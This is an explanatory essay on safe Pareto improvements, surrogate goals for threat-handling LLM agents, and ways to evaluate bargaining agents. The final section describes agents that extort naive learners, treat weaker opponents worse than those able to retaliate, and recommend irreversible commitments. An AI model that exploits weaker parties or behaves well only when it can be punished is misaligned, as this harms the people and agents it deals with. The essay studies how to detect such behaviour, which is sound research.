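Players who can't agree on fair terms may still agree to make their disagreements less destructive. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to the way players bargain a *safe* Pareto improvement if it does this however the original bargaining would have gone. Players can therefore accept such a change without predicting who would have won.

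In their example, two countries want the same desert, which has oil. Each appoints a representative to decide whether to claim it. By default the representatives would send armies, and if both claimed the desert there would be a war. The countries instead agree to send no armies, and tell the representatives to treat a clash of claims as if it were a war. The representatives face the same choice as before and should make the same decisions, but nobody dies if both claim the desert.

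*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of chicken in which X and Y can each dare or swerve. Y can also concede, which gives X 8 points and Y 0 whatever X does. Y would never choose to concede, because swerving gives him at least 1 point. But 8 is the largest total in the game, and the players can use this outcome if they can sign a binding contract that includes payments.

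Under the contract, X and Y each write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper. Unless both write "dare", Y concedes and X pays him part of her 8 points: 3 if only she wrote "dare", 4 if neither did, and 5 if only he did. If both write "dare", they draw lots, crashing with probability 5/12 and swerving otherwise.

| Choices | Original scores (X, Y) | Scores under the contract (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|
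| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only X dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only Y dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each score under the contract is half the original plus 2.5, so the players' incentives stay the same. With or without the contract, X does better by daring only if the chance that Y dares is below one in six. If the players choose as they would have done without the contract, neither can lose by signing, even if each is sure that the other would have backed down. By contrast, a coin toss to decide who gets to dare would give each of them 3 on average, so a player who expected 5 would refuse it.

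The contract has to keep some risk of a crash. If it gave the players 3 each when both wrote "dare", neither could lose by writing it. Both would then write it, and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would get only 3.

The players may still disagree about which contract to sign. X could propose one that adds 2 points to her score in every row and nothing to Y's. That contract is also a safe Pareto improvement, and so is one that gives the 2 points to Y instead. If the players can't agree on a contract, they play the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of several sizes and found that allowing payments made safe improvements much more common and more valuable, but also tended to make choosing between them a harder bargaining problem.

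In some games, no contract with payments between the players is a safe improvement. This is the case here without Y's option to concede, since every outcome except a crash then gives the players 6 points in total. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The players agree never to crash, but to pay the outsider 24 points if both write "dare", which leaves them with −9 each, as before. They sell the outsider the right to this payment in advance. An outsider who thinks each player dares one time in six would pay up to 2/3 of a point for it, so each player gains up to 1/3 of a point whatever happens.

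A more general worry is that players will demand more from the start if they expect conflict to do little harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes an agent that asks for 60% because it expects the other side to sign a contract limiting the harm from conflict. It would have asked for 50% if it had known the other side would refuse. The other side then has a reason not to sign. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each player would choose to use programs that renegotiate when their demands clash. According to the Center, the proof assumes that the players commit simultaneously and can check how each other's programs would have responded to different opponents.

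It also matters whether agents play equivalent games the same way. Language models may not, since their choices can change when the moves are relabeled.

The same approach could shorten a standoff in the repeated dilemma. Suppose the programs simulate the standoff and X gives way after 30 of 100 rounds. Playing it out for real would leave each player with 240 points, but if they adopt the simulated result at once, each gets 300. This works only if each program holds out exactly as long in the simulation as it would with real points at stake.

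### Redirecting threats

A player can also make threats against himself less harmful. Suppose Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob gives his AI agent the surrogate goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, which it values as much as preventing the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work and costs her the same to carry out, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob is unharmed.

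Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried this with language models in 101 scenarios. They wanted a model to give in to threats of burning money exactly as often as it had to equivalent ordinary threats. A prompt that explained the idea worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, did much better, and so did a three-step procedure. The model first checks for a threat to burn money, then rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and finally responds to the rewritten version without seeing the original. This prevents the knowledge that the threat is harmless from making the model resist more.

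The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuned models. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats. More seriously, the experiment didn't include Alice, so it couldn't test whether she would believe that the agent cares about the burning money. If she doesn't, she will go on threatening to buy advertisements.

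### What to measure besides average reward

An agent that gets 3.73 from naive learners and 1 from everyone else averages about 2.37 if it meets both groups equally often, the same as an agent that gets 2.37 from everyone. Someone deciding which agent to deploy would want to see their scores against each group.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an evaluation can easily report how the players divided the gains. It subtracts the mutual-defection score of 1 from each player's average and divides the agent's gain by its opponent's, which gives the extortion factor the agent achieved. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS gained about 36 times as much as the naive learner it played, Shaper 4.4 times and the COALA-PG reconstruction 1.1 times. The total also matters, because the COALA-PG reconstruction and the naive learner divided their gains almost equally but had the lowest combined score. In games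 without an obvious fair split, an evaluation should report the result under several standards of fairness.

An agent may treat equals well only because they can retaliate, so its behaviour towards weaker opponents should be tested separately. Those opponents should include some that learn slowly, forget earlier rounds or never refuse. One warning sign is an opponent that ends up with less than it could have guaranteed itself, as ShapeLLM's opponent did in the prisoner's dilemma. The agent should also be tested against opponents trained to exploit it, as in Wang and colleagues' bargaining game.

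An agent's results can differ greatly between unfamiliar partners and partners from the same training run. Stastny and colleagues' agents, for instance, did much worse with partners that had a different standard of fairness. Evaluators should therefore test agents with people and with other developers' agents, and report how much the scores drop.

The harm from failed bargaining can be measured by how often talks fail, how long standoffs last and how much both sides lose. A low failure rate isn't always good, because an agent that accepts every offer, however unfair, never fails to reach a deal. The randomized refusals that Yudkowsky recommends are meant to make talks fail occasionally. Failure rates are therefore meaningful only alongside data on how the players divide the gains.

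Averages can also hide a rare disaster. An agent that wins 1 point in each of 99 games of chicken and loses 100 in one crash has an average close to zero, and a test of fifty games may not include the crash. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to look for earlier signs, such as models recommending irreversible commitments without considering alternatives. Evaluators could also run the same negotiation with and without an agreement that makes conflict less damaging, and check whether the agent's opening demand is higher with the agreement.
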